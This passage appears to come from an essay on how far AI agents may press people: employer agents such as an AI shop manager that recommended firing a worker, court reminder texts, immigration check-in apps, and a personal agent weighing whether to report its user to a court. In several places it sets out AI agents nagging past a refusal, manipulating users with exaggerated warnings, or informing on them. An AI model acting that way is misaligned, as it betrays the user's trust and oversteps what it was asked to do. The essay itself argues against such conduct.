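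In England and Wales, controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner has been a crime since 2015 if it is repeated or continuous and has a serious effect, meaning that the victim fears violence on at least two occasions or suffers serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts their daily life. Lena's reminders are far from meeting this definition. But an abuser wouldn't avoid liability just because software sent the messages.

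An off switch protects Paul, who risks an argument at most, but it may not protect someone whose partner would punish her for using it. Organisations that support survivors also warn that suddenly cutting off an abuser's access can make him more dangerous. The agent is safer if it never collects information an abuser would want. It can remind both partners without recording where they are, when they read a message or how often they refused, and Nina and Omar would hardly notice the difference.

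## Agents that press employees for an employer

Many employees would also hesitate to use an off switch, because the agent sending the reminders belongs to the employer who pays their wages and judges their work. But they agreed to do the job, which gives the employer a much better claim than Lena had about the attic.

### Uber's messages to drivers

The best-known early case involved Uber drivers, who had no agreed hours. In April 2017, Noam Scheiber reported in The New York Times on how Uber kept them driving. When a driver tried to log off, the app might display a message that he was $10 away from earning $330, with a prompt to confirm that he wanted to stop. The app also offered drivers their next ride before the current one had ended, much as Netflix lines up the next episode. Some male managers texted drivers under women's names, such as "Laura", to suggest where to go next.

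Uber gained from having more drivers out because passengers wait less. It also paid drivers by the ride, so they weren't paid for the time they spent waiting between rides. A spokesman replied that "any driver can stop work literally at the tap of a button". After drivers complained that they couldn't take breaks, Uber let them pause new requests.

The spokesman was right that a driver could leave, but the $330 target gave him no reason to continue. If the next ride pays $10 and takes half an hour, including the wait, he earns $20 an hour before fuel, whether the ride brings his total to $330 or to $310. The message would have helped him keep to his own plan if he had chosen $330 as his goal that morning, but the app set it. The message resembles a companion chatbot's "one more thing", which also appears when somebody is trying to leave. The messages from "Laura" were worse, because drivers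 were mistaken about who was writing to them.

### Agents at work in 2025 and 2026

Office software presses employees more gently. Microsoft sells an agent called Facilitator for meetings in Teams, its workplace chat and video program. Microsoft advertises that Facilitator reminds people of the time halfway through a meeting and near the end, and sends assignments to Microsoft's task planner for follow-up. Neowin's *This new feature in Teams could save you lots of time* also mentions unprompted reminders about tasks. According to Microsoft's help page, Facilitator tags an absent colleague in the meeting chat if people keep mentioning her. Microsoft's Channel Agent manages a team's tasks and shares status reports, according to the company's FAQ.

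These are reminders rather than pressure, but an agent can also create the obligation it later reminds people about. MilanMohapatra (2025) announced on a Microsoft blog that Facilitator could pull tasks out of a meeting's transcript. Suppose an employee says, "I could have a look at that," and the agent lists it as her task. She may have meant it only as an offer, but her colleagues can now see a task with her name on it, and she may get a reminder about it next week. The agent should ask her to confirm the task before reminding her about it.

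In April 2026 a startup called Andon Labs opened Andon Market, an experimental shop in San Francisco with human staff and an AI manager, Luna, which runs on Claude models. In August the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) attributes the dismissal to Luna. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna issued repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) nevertheless describes the decision as Luna's.

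Other workers called working under an AI agent nauseating and disgusting, according to the Israeli news site ynet. But the shop is a poor guide to how other workplaces will turn out. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs, and few employers would let an agent run a shop to see what happens.

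### The employer's case

Someone who takes a job promises to do certain work for pay, so the employer has standing to ask for that work. A supervisor who asks on Tuesday for a report that was due on Monday is doing her job, and she doesn't need the employee's permission each time. Colleagues also have an interest, since late work often delays theirs. If a supervisor may send such a reminder, there seems to be no reason an agent may not send it for her.

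Software may also be fairer than a supervisor who presses the people she dislikes more than her friends. OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), which reports on a survey of employers, lists consistency and objectivity among the possible gains. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (2022) offers some experimental support. In a 15-day field experiment in an Alibaba warehouse, Bing Bai and colleagues randomly assigned workers to get their lists of products to collect either from a person or from a machine that seemed to use an algorithm. Both followed the same rule, but workers rated the machine's assignments about one standard deviation fairer, and those who got them collected products roughly 16% to 18% more efficiently.

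The effect was large and lasted beyond the first day. But the same rule applied to everyone, so the machine can't have been fairer. Workers only trusted it more, perhaps because a machine has no friends to favor. The experiment also dealt with assigning tasks, and people may feel differently about a machine that asks why they haven't finished.

AI managers aren't always consistent. Someone had to remind Luna of a policy it had written. A language model that decides case by case may treat employees less evenly than a simple program that sends everyone the same message the morning after a missed deadline. But consistency can also be unkind. The simple program would send the same message to an employee who forgot and to one whose child is in hospital, while a good supervisor would treat them differently.

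### Why an employee can't simply say no

A user can delete a companion app she dislikes, but an employee who mutes her employer's agent may have to explain herself at her next review, so even a polite reminder can carry an implied threat. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes research in a dozen countries in which drivers for ride apps said they had accepted unsafe rides. They feared that refusing would lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk, and this fear could influence them even if no message mentioned ratings.

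An agent can also keep a complete record of refusals, which few supervisors would bother to do. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a 2020 case in which a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo. Its system had reduced workers' access to shifts after they missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. The system did not take the reason for an absence into account, though the reason determined whether the worker had done anything wrong.

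Records of ignored reminders have the same defect. Suppose Ana and Ben each finish 19 of 20 tasks on time. Ana answers every reminder within minutes, while Ben works from a paper list and never opens them. A dashboard that measures responsiveness scores Ana at 100% and Ben at zero, although they are equally punctual. Once Ben finds out, he will either start answering reminders, which takes time away from his tasks, or tap "done" early, as Alex might with the car service. If he taps early, the manager will know less about his work than she did before.

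Employers can reduce this risk by keeping reminders out of evaluations. They lose little, since they can still see whether the work arrived on time. An employee who knows that her answers won't affect her evaluation can also answer honestly, and "I'm stuck and need help" is much more useful to her manager than a ticked box.

The word "assistant" can also mislead employees. An agent that drafts an employee's emails and tidies her calendar seems to be on her side, so she may tell it things that she wouldn't tell her manager. She might ask it to help word an apology for falling behind while caring for her father. But her employer is normally the operator, and could instruct the agent to report who is falling behind. If it does so without her knowledge, it has gained her confidence under false pretences, even if every message it sent her was true. Some proposals would give people agents that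 owe loyalty to them alone. Even without such loyalty, a workplace agent should tell her, before she confides in it, what her manager can see.

### What surveys and experiments have found

The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States about 15 uses of "algorithmic management", meaning software that takes over some of a manager's tasks, with or without AI. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firms had at least one such tool, compared with 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. These figures include programs that draw up shift schedules, so they don't measure how many firms use software to press employees.

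In the European countries, 69% of firms had software that gives workers instructions, 67% had software that monitors them, and 35% had software that evaluates them. Across all the countries, firms were more likely to use software to reward good work (23%) than to punish poor work (14%). More than three-quarters of American managers reported at least 10 of the 15 uses. An employer with more of these tools can more easily include an ignored instruction in a worker's evaluation.

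Sixty percent of the managers thought the software had improved their decisions, partly by giving them more autonomy. The survey covered only managers, so it doesn't show whether their staff gained or lost autonomy. Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the software still had at least one concern about it. The most common, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% saw inadequate protection of workers' physical or mental health. Managers have little reason to exaggerate such problems in their own firms, so these figures may well be too low.

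TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, responded to the same survey in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), calling the adoption rates alarming and the protections inadequate. Nearly 90% of managers said that their firms had some safeguard, such as guidelines or an audit, and almost two-thirds of firms consulted workers. But guidelines count as a safeguard even if nobody reads them, and the OECD itself wants more research on which safeguards work.

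CEC European Managers' *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (2026) reports that 75% of participating workers in a survey by two EU agencies, Eurofound and the European Labour Authority, said their time was constantly tracked. Its summary of the survey doesn't explain how the agencies chose the participants, so the figure may not hold for European workers in general.

The evidence on stress and output is older and mostly concerns monitoring. Employers usually justify monitoring by its effect on performance, but on average it seems to have none. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples with over 23,000 people and found no sign that monitoring improved performance (the correlation was −0.01). They found a small association with more stress (0.11), which means that monitoring accounts for only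 about 1% of the differences in stress between people.

Mistakes matter more when software can cut off someone's income. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli summarise, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. The companies later cleared nearly half of those people, or roughly 15% of everyone surveyed, although people with a grievance may have been more willing to take part.

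None of this research tested an agent that chases office workers for overdue work, answers their excuses and follows up the next day. The warehouse experiment suggests that people may be quite happy to take instructions from software. The findings on monitoring suggest that watching employees more closely is unlikely to raise output much.

### "Undue pressure" in European law

Article 12 of the European Union's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) forbids companies from using automated systems "in a manner that puts undue pressure on platform workers" or otherwise endangers their safety or health.

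The clause covers few of the people who will meet workplace agents. It applies to digital labour platforms, companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that use automated monitoring or decisions to help organise paid work at customers' request through an app or website. An insurance company that gives its staff an AI assistant isn't one. A "platform worker" must also be employed, or be treated as employed by law, so the clause doesn't protect a genuinely self-employed courier. Another article makes employment easier to establish by presuming it when the facts show that the platform directs and controls someone's work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

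The directive doesn't define "undue pressure", so courts will have to decide what it means. The word "otherwise" suggests that the drafters saw undue pressure as a danger to health, in which case a merely annoying message wouldn't count. On that reading, Uber's $330 message might be lawful early in a shift but unlawful after ten hours of driving. Each member state sets its own penalties for breaking this clause, whereas the directive sets a common ceiling for fines under its rules on data and automated decisions.

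Those data rules also protect the self-employed. Platforms may not process data on a person's emotional or psychological state or on private conversations, or collect data about people while they are neither working nor offering to work. A platform therefore probably couldn't record that an off-duty courier had ignored a message at 10 p.m. A human must make any decision to suspend or end someone's account. The human review of Luna's recommendation might have satisfied that rule had it applied in San Francisco, but review doesn't protect workers if the reviewer approves every recommendation. Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026, before the directive's deadline, for firing drivers through automated systems, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

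Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, as Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of it into law, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that hadn't published a draft.

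The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) quotes a European Commission vice-president who urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing labour law. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late. A courier in Berlin generally can't rely on the clause against a private company until Germany turns the directive into national law, because the directive itself binds only governments.

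### Messages after hours and software that reads moods

Right-to-disconnect laws apply to many more employees. Some restrict the employer from making contact, while others let the employee ignore it, and this difference matters for agents that send messages on an employer's behalf. Since 2022, Portugal has required employers not to contact workers during their rest periods, except in emergencies. Since August 2024, Australia has let employees refuse to read or answer messages outside working hours, unless the refusal is unreasonable. French companies with at least 50 employees have had to negotiate their own arrangements since 2017. The EU has no general right to disconnect yet, but the European Commission is consulting employers and unions on further measures, according to its *Future of Work in Europe*.

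Portugal's approach, which gives employers a duty not to message employees at night, suits agents best because an employer can comply by changing a single setting. A right to ignore messages protects an employee only if she feels safe using it, and the messages still reach her phone.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, but not from the content of written text. An employer's agent therefore may not listen for irritation in an employee's voice to find the moment when she is most likely to give in. Unless the employer can show a medical or safety reason, the agent also may not listen for exhaustion in order to spare her a reminder. That is a small loss, because the agent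 can ask her whether this is a good time.

Under this ban, the agent could still look for signs of guilt in her emails. If she worked for a platform, the directive would forbid that too, because its rule covers any data on a person's emotional state. Ordinary employees have to rely on general data protection law and the AI Act's ban on manipulation, which applies only where the harm is significant.

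### One overdue report

Priya works from nine to five at an insurance company. She owes her manager, Dan, a report that was due on Monday at noon. On Tuesday her employer's agent writes, "The claims report was due yesterday. When can you send it?"

The message is fair at 3 p.m. because she is at work, she agreed to write the report, and the question lets her explain. If she answers, "Thursday. Finance hasn't sent me the figures," the agent should record Thursday as the new date, unless Dan objects, and offer to remind Finance. She has given a good answer, so the agent shouldn't ask again at 4 p.m. as if she had refused.

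The same message puts more pressure on Priya at 10 p.m. She isn't being asked to work that night, but she may wonder whether Dan expects it, and she can't easily ask him at that hour. In Portugal her employer would probably be breaking the law. In Australia she could normally leave the message until morning, and in France her rights would depend on what her company had agreed. The employer gains almost nothing from sending the message at night, because a report that is already a day and a half late can usually wait until 9 a.m. If a regulator needs the report at 8 a.m., Dan should phone her himself, explain why, and apologise. Priya should be able to ask for evening messages, but the agent shouldn't infer from one 10 p.m. login that she wants them.

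Now suppose that the agent writes at 3 p.m. and copies Dan in. Telling someone else is escalation, but unlike a husband who hears about an electricity bill, Dan is owed the report and is entitled to know that it is late. Copying him still makes the message read as a complaint to Priya's boss before she has had a chance to answer, and she has to reply in front of him. If the report is late because of a miscarriage, she may not want to tell a piece of software at all, and the copied message leaves her little time to decide how to tell Dan.

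The agent should write to her alone first: "I'll tell Dan tomorrow at ten that the report is late. Do you want to tell him yourself, or add anything?" Then Dan needs to know only that it is late and when she expects to finish, both of which he could have learned by asking her. The agent shouldn't tell him that she opened the message twice on Tuesday evening without replying, which he couldn't have learned that way.

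## Text messages that tell defendants to come to court

Unlike Priya, who chose her job and can quit, a defendant can't withdraw from a criminal case. Nearly half of American counties now remind people of their court dates or plan to, often by text. Some large trials of these texts have had impressive results, but the texts also help an authority that can jail the people who receive them.

### Why people miss court

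Someone accused of a minor offence usually waits for her court date at home. If she misses it, the judge may issue a bench warrant, an order to arrest her. Police seldom look for her, so the arrest may come months later, at a traffic stop. *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which such arrests make up 14% to 30% of all jail admissions.

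Some people skip court on purpose, but others forget or can't get a lift, childcare or time off work. According to *End-to-End Optimization and Learning of Fair Court Schedules* (2024), courts usually give defendants' scheduling preferences the lowest priority, and poverty is the factor most consistently associated with missing court.

### New York's forms and texts

In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020), Fishbane, Ouss and Shah studied people in New York City who had received a summons for offences such as disorderly conduct or trespassing in a park. The old summons form gave the court date near the bottom, below details like the defendant's height and hair colour, and mentioned the warrant for missing court only on the back. The researchers helped the city move the date and place to the top and print the warning in bold on the front.

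Police officers began using the new forms at different times in 2016, so the researchers could compare people who got an officer's last old forms with people who got the same officer's first new ones. The new form cut the share who missed court by 6.2 percentage points, from 47%.

A second study covered the 23,243 defendants (11%) who chose to give the officer a phone number. The researchers randomly assigned them to get either no texts or three, sent seven, three and one days before the hearing. Without texts, 37.9% missed court. Texts that helped people plan, for example by suggesting an alarm, lowered this by 6 percentage points. Texts that warned of a warrant and possible arrest lowered it by 8.9 points, and a mixture of the two lowered it by 9.9.

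The warning may have worked by informing people or by frightening them. All of these defendants had the new form, which already included the warning, but in an online experiment, only 52% of New Yorkers who had just looked at that form could recall that the penalty was a warrant. So the texts probably told many defendants something they didn't know, though the trial can't rule out fear.

Most people don't think of missed court dates as mistakes. Fishbane and colleagues asked the public how to deal with missed duties. For lapses like unpaid bills, 65% preferred reminders or clearer paperwork to harsher penalties, but only 43% did for missed court dates.

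### Trials elsewhere

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues worked with the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer. They randomly assigned 5,709 clients, some facing felony charges, to get texts or not. The texts cut the share who got a warrant at their next court date from 12.1% to 9.7%, and the share jailed over a missed date during the experiment from 6.6% to 5.2%.

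That is one fewer warrant for about every 40 people texted. Even if each of the three reminders annoyed people as much as the Danish charity's emails did, at $2.35 each, the annoyance would add up to about $280 per warrant avoided. Most people would presumably pay more than that to avoid an arrest. Of the 2,898 clients in the text group, 107 opted out, 57 of them because the office had the wrong number.

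Other trials had mixed results. The table sets Santa Clara's beside the five earlier trials that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list.

| Trial | Defendants | Missed court or got a warrant without texts | Change with texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2016–17 | 23,243 | 37.9% | −8 points |
| Santa Clara County, 2022–23 | 5,709 | 12.1% | −2.5 points |
| Unnamed city and county, 2018–19 | 30,870 | 21% | −8.2 points |
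| Shasta County, housed defendants, 2021 | 1,096 | About 50% | About −5 points, not clearly different from zero |
| Shasta County, unhoused defendants, 2021 | 363 | Much higher than for housed defendants | No effect found |
| Trial published in 2018 | 10,228 | 13% | −2 points, not clearly different from zero |
| Trial in 2017 | 946 | 22.5% | +1.8 points, not clearly different from zero |

The 2017 trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The Shasta County trial is more informative because the researchers looked into why the texts did so little. *Can Text Messages Reduce Incarceration in Rural and Vulnerable Populations?* (Owens and Sloan, 2022) reports that about 47% of the phone numbers in this rural Californian court's records were wrong or incomplete. According to J-PAL, missed court dates fell by 9.5 percentage points among housed defendants whom a text reached, a drop similar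 to the one in New York.

Only 35% of the unhoused defendants who should have got a text received one. The researchers found no significant effect even among these, so wrong numbers don't explain the result. Someone who sleeps outdoors may have nowhere to charge a phone or leave her belongings, and a text doesn't help with either. The Shasta court also learned its schedule only three days ahead, which left defendants little time to arrange childcare or a lift. Twenty-three people replied to the texts, but the researchers didn't answer, in keeping with the trial's rules.

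The texts reduced missed court dates, so forgetting and confusion clearly cause some of them. But in New York about 30% of defendants still missed court after three texts, so roughly four-fifths of the missed dates remained. The evidence that adding practical help would prevent more of them is weak so far. J-PAL's *Costs of Failure to Appear for Arraignment*, on the trial in the unnamed city and county, reports that reminders with personal assistance worked no better than reminders alone. However, that assistance was given by phone and may not have included a ride to the courthouse.

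Distrust may also limit who gets the texts. Only about one in nine New York defendants gave the police officer a phone number, and people from neighbourhoods with more Black or Hispanic residents were less likely to do so. Fishbane and colleagues can't tell whether these people mistrusted the police or whether officers asked them less often.

### The case for the court's reminder

A court gains when defendants turn up, because each warrant for a missed court date costs New York about $21 in judges' and staff time. The defendant usually gains much more. About 66% of people who come to court for a New York summons have their case dismissed, sometimes with conditions. People with open warrants often avoid hospitals and regular jobs, and avoid calling the police even when they are victims of a crime. Fishbane and colleagues estimate that the form and texts prevented at least 30,000 warrants in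 three years.

The court can also point out that the defendant already has a legal duty to attend, and that the text doesn't add to the penalty for staying away. This is a strong defence of a plain reminder, and a better one than Lena has, because she invented Paul's duty to clear the attic.

The argument that reminders serve the defendant's own interests is weaker when the charge is serious. A man who expects ten years in prison may be better off, in a purely selfish sense, if he leaves the country. Reminding him is still acceptable, but mainly because he has a duty to attend and other people have an interest in his trial.

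### Messages that stress punishment

The text message "Missing court can lead to your arrest" describes a penalty that already exists, as does a bill reminder that mentions a late fee. Neither is pressure in itself. The court message is a warning about what somebody else may do if the defendant's lawyer sends it, but it is closer to a threat if the court sends it, because the court issues the warrants.

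In Santa Clara, the defense sent the texts. Clients who hadn't replied YES by the day before the hearing got a sharper message, reproduced in Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' manuscript, that began "You have NOT confirmed you will attend court tomorrow." It warned that the judge might issue a warrant and gave the lawyer's name and number for anyone who couldn't come. The capitals are a little stern, but these clients hadn't refused to attend, and the message offered them a way to get help.

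Shasta County's old automated phone call was harsher, warning of a new criminal charge, an arrest warrant and a longer sentence. All of this may have been true, but a list of punishments can mislead if it leaves out facts that would reassure the defendant. In New York, for example, most summons cases end in dismissal, and judges often cancel the warrant when someone who missed a court date comes in voluntarily. A defendant who has heard only about arrest may decide it is safer to stay away from court for good.

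### Defendants who reject the charge or the law

A defendant who thinks she is innocent still has good reason to attend, since she can say so at the hearing. It is harder to know what to say to someone who thinks the law itself is wrong or that the court has no authority over her.

Philosophers disagree about whether and why people should obey the law. H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who benefit from others' obedience to shared rules owe them obedience in return. On this view, a defendant who relies on the courts to deter burglars should appear when a court summons her. A. John Simmons objected in 1979 that most people don't really accept these benefits, because they would get them whether they wanted them or not. He concluded that most citizens have no general duty to obey the law. John Rawls instead based the duty on justice, arguing that people should support and comply with just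 institutions that apply to them. The duty then depends on how just the court is, and a defendant whose neighbour was jailed because he couldn't afford bail may doubt that the court is just.

A reminder doesn't need to settle this dispute. "Your hearing is on Thursday at 9:30" is useful whichever of them is right, because a warrant will have the same effect on her. But a sender who writes "You owe it to your community to attend" is using guilt to take a side on a question the defendant may have thought about carefully.

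Some people who break a law on principle want to appear in court. Martin Luther King wrote in 1963 that someone who breaks an unjust law should do so openly and accept the penalty. A protester who follows his example will be glad of the reminder. But if a protester has decided on principle to stay away, sending her a tenth text is only an attempt to wear her down. The court has lawful powers to deal with her absence and doesn't need to nag her as well.

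### When the reminder also reports

Santa Clara's texts produced information that courts would like to have. Among clients who confirmed that they would attend, 2.9% got a warrant at their first date, compared with 16.8% of those who didn't confirm. A judge who treated an unanswered text as a sign that someone will run would usually be wrong, because 83% of the people who didn't confirm got no warrant. Some of them had probably never seen the message.

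Some authorities already combine check-ins with reporting. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that detains and deports immigrants, assigns a phone app called SmartLINK to people it releases while their cases continue. The app, which the private contractor BI developed for ICE, tracks their location and prompts them at random times to verify their identity by face or voice. One asylum seeker told CBS News that he had to send a photograph every week. In *History repeats itself* (2026), the computer scientist Kentrell Owens reports that 135,279 people had to use the app in February 2026, for an average of 865 days.

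The defence of court texts mostly fails for SmartLINK, the app ICE uses to track immigrants. The app creates new duties, since nobody had to photograph herself at a random hour before ICE required it, and new ways to fail them. In a 2016 pilot, 56% of the face checks failed, according to government documents obtained by campaign groups. The technology has since improved. ICE's *Tech and Privacy Questions* gives a match rate of 98.5% and says that a person reviews a suspected mismatch before anyone acts on it. But in The Markup's *Meet SmartLINK, the App Tracking Nearly a Quarter Million Immigrants* (2022), immigrants said they worried that officials would mistake technical faults for disobedience.

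*Understanding experiences with compulsory immigration surveillance in the U.S.* (Owens, Eiger and colleagues, 2025) reports that a failed check-in can lead to stricter monitoring or detention. The researchers interviewed nine advocates who had supported thousands of immigrants, and concluded that nobody should use the app and that better design couldn't fix it. Advocates probably hear most from people with bad experiences, but the researchers had good reason not to interview the immigrants themselves, because ICE had reportedly targeted people who criticised it.

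People also can't easily find out what the app records. ICE says on its page that SmartLINK "is not capable of persistent tracking" on a person's own phone. That was true of the July 2023 version, but Owens found that the April 2025 version had permission to read a phone's location in the background. This doesn't prove that anyone used the permission, but ICE's statement was out of date.

ICE could reply that the app keeps people out of detention and gets them to court. It reports that 95% of people under electronic monitoring attended their final hearing, while a study of earlier cases put attendance among immigrants in general at 83%. But the same study found that 96% of those with lawyers attended all their hearings. Having a lawyer may therefore improve attendance as much as monitoring does, though people who find a lawyer may already be more determined to attend.

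ICE's wider measure of compliance is also generous, because it counts everyone still in the programme as compliant. ICE's 2023 table gives a rate of 94.9% on this measure, compared with 89.5% among people who had left the programme. ICE ended this supervision for about 90% of participants, most of whom still had open cases, so neither figure shows how many would have kept attending until their cases ended.

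The claim that both sides gain has become especially doubtful for immigration check-ins, where arrests increased in 2025 and 2026, according to ASAP, a legal group for asylum seekers. *Deportation Trap* (Konig and Watts, 2026) describes a spate of arrests at routine check-ins and critics' doubts about the app's reliability. A reminder to attend such an appointment may still be worth having, because missing it can also lead to detention, but the sender can't honestly present it as a favour.

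BI's owner, the private prison company GEO Group, may even gain when people fail. *The big and growing business of ICE ankle monitors* (Terpstra, 2026) found that ICE's move from the cheap app to GPS ankle monitors was bringing significant revenue to GEO, the largest private operator of ICE detention centres. *ICE steps up surveillance of immigrants with increased electronic monitoring* (Daly, 2026) reports that around San Francisco even people without a criminal record increasingly wear the monitors. ICE officers, not BI, decide who wears one, but a company that earns more from stricter supervision is still a poor choice to run the reminders meant to prevent it.

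### Should her own agent press harder?

Suppose Grace has a summons for drinking beer in a park, with a hearing on Thursday at 9:30. Her personal agent found the date in a photograph of the summons. It reminds her on Wednesday evening, and she replies that she isn't going.

The agent has a better case for persisting here than with an electricity bill. An arrest is worse than a late fee, and by Thursday afternoon it will be too late for Grace to appear in court on time. Grace may also not know that missing the date can lead to a warrant. In a more serious case, a victim or witness might have taken the day off work to be there.

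But Grace's duty to attend is to the court, and the court hasn't asked her agent to enforce it. Even if it had, the agent works for her. She may know something the agent doesn't, for example that her lawyer has arranged to appear without her. The agent could also be wrong about the law. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), public defenders complain that they have to talk clients out of ideas from ChatGPT. And if the agent nags her about this hearing until she mutes it, she won't get a reminder of the next one.

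The agent should answer her refusal once: "If you miss it, the judge may issue a warrant for your arrest. Is something stopping you? I can help you ask for another date or find a lawyer." This tells her something she may not know and offers help with obstacles that a court's text can't address. If she says she has no one to look after her son, the agent can look for a sitter or draft a request for a new date. If she answers, "I know, and I'm still not going," it should stop. It could write again if something changed, for instance if the court moved the hearing.

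The agent shouldn't exaggerate the danger to get her to court. In Santa Clara, only half of the people with warrants went to jail within two years. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a red flag for manipulation. "I told you that you would go to jail because saying so works" fails that check.

### Should it tell the court?

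The agent can contact the court on Grace's behalf or report her to it. If she is ill, a message she has approved asking for a new date may save her from a warrant. Reporting that she doesn't intend to come is ethically different, even if the report contains the same facts.

The best argument for reporting her is that courts belong to everybody, so loyalty to a friend shouldn't stop a person from helping one work properly. A few hours' notice might also let the court give her slot to someone else. But the court will discover her absence at 9:30 anyway. A report would mainly add her reason, and "she said she wasn't going" could make an apparent mistake look like deliberate defiance.

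Reporting would also undermine the reminders. If people knew their agents might inform on them, many would hide their summonses from the agents, including people who would have missed court only because they forgot. Similar mistrust may be one reason so few New Yorkers gave the police a phone number.

AI companies' published rules are cautious about reporting. Anthropic's constitution discusses a much more serious case, in which Claude discovers that an operator is running a massive financial fraud. Anthropic warns that Claude may lack context, can't always check the evidence, could be tricked, and might repeat the same error across many conversations. It therefore prefers that Claude raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take "more drastic unilateral actions". It also asks Claude to basically rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI similarly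 tells models not to make enforcing laws or morality a goal.

If an agent shouldn't report a massive fraud on its own initiative, it certainly shouldn't report a missed hearing over a can of beer. But Anthropic's reasons are mostly about the chance of error, so they will weaken as models get better at judging evidence. The argument from trust will still hold, because users have even more reason to hide things from an agent that reports them accurately.

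An exception for danger to other people, such as a threat to kill a witness, would apply to the threat and not to the hearing. An agent supplied by a court or probation office is also different, because its operator may require it to report. Like an employer's agent, it should tell the user so before she confides in it, and she should be free to use another agent to plan her defence. A court can also order a company to hand over her own agent's records, so that agent shouldn't keep Grace's reasons for staying away once it no longer needs them to help her.

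## Whose interests the agent should weigh

A court, an employer, a partner, a doctor and an app's maker can all want something from an agent's user. The right response has depended on the case so far, so it helps to compare the cases and then ask whether one principle could cover them all.

### The eight cases side by side

| Case | Who asked for the pressure? | Who gains if the user complies? | By what means? | Can the user stop it? | Who learns of a refusal? |
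|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders to save or give | A bank or charity | The saver; the charity | Plain reminders | Usually, by unsubscribing | The sender |
| Claude's bedtime messages | Apparently nobody | The user, if she is tired | Advice, repeated after a refusal | Not reliably | Nobody she knows |
| Agents that users set on themselves | The user | The user, if it works | Whatever she chose | Usually | Nobody, unless she arranged it |
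| Companion apps that plead | The maker, or nobody | The maker | Guilt, pleading, hints | Yes, by closing the app | The maker |
| Medication reminders | The user, a doctor or a care home | Mostly the user | Reminders, then reporting | At home, yes; in care, often not | A nurse, doctor or relative |
| Reminders for a partner | The other partner | Both, or mainly the other partner | Repetition "until it's done" | Only if the couple agreed on it | The other partner |
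| An employer's agent | The employer | The employer and colleagues | Reminders, with a manager's power behind them | Yes, but it may cost her | Often the manager |
| Court texts | A court or defence lawyer | The court and usually the defendant | Reminders and warnings of arrest | The texts, yes; the hearing, no | The sender |

No single column separates the acceptable cases from the bad ones. A court benefits from the texts it sends, but they are mostly defensible. The Filipino savers who chose their own penalties asked for the pressure, but many of them lost money. The column on means can mislead too. A programmer can ignore four messages a day from an agent he set up himself more easily than one polite question from an agent whose logs his manager can read.

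The companion apps are the worst case, because the user didn't ask for the pleading and doesn't benefit from it. Being able to close the app helps less than it seems to, because the pleading makes closing it difficult.

### The same message from a different sender

A reminder to take a blood pressure pill might come from an agent that a patient set up to look after her health, or from one whose maker earns money from her insurer for every dose she confirms. In a similar example from Jenkins and colleagues, an agent that nudges someone to stand up because her vital signs suggest a health risk may support her interests, but the same nudge may be exploitative manipulation if it is sent mainly to meet an insurer's requirements.

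The word "exploitative" needs some defence here, because the patient's blood pressure falls whether or not the agent works for her. The difference appears when she misses a dose. In *Combodied Agents*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that she may have forgotten, be confused, have side effects or have refused on purpose, and that sending another reminder doesn't reveal which. An agent that works for her has a reason to find out. One that earns money from confirmed doses needs only a tap on "taken", and side effects such as dizziness make her less likely to give it.

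She would probably also answer differently if she knew about the insurer. If the insurer openly offered her a discount for taking her pills and she accepted, she would have made a deal and might be happy with it. A patient who couldn't afford the full premium would have less choice.

It can also matter who asked for a message, as with bedtime messages and Uber's $330 target, or who learns of a refusal. For example, the text "Your hearing is on Thursday at 9:30" is safer to ignore when it comes from a defence lawyer, who has to keep her clients' confidences, than when it comes from a probation office, which might record the lack of a reply.

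The person reading these messages can't tell whose interests they serve. An agent can fix much of this problem by adding one sentence, such as "Your insurer asked for this reminder and will see your answer." A company that would be embarrassed to include that sentence should reconsider the arrangement.

### A child to collect

Telling the user whose interests are involved does not settle what the agent should do when those interests conflict. Suppose Marta has promised her husband, Jonas, to collect their six-year-old son, Leo, from his after-school club at 5:30 on Thursday. When her paid hours end at five, she is in the middle of a bid for a new client and wants to stay.

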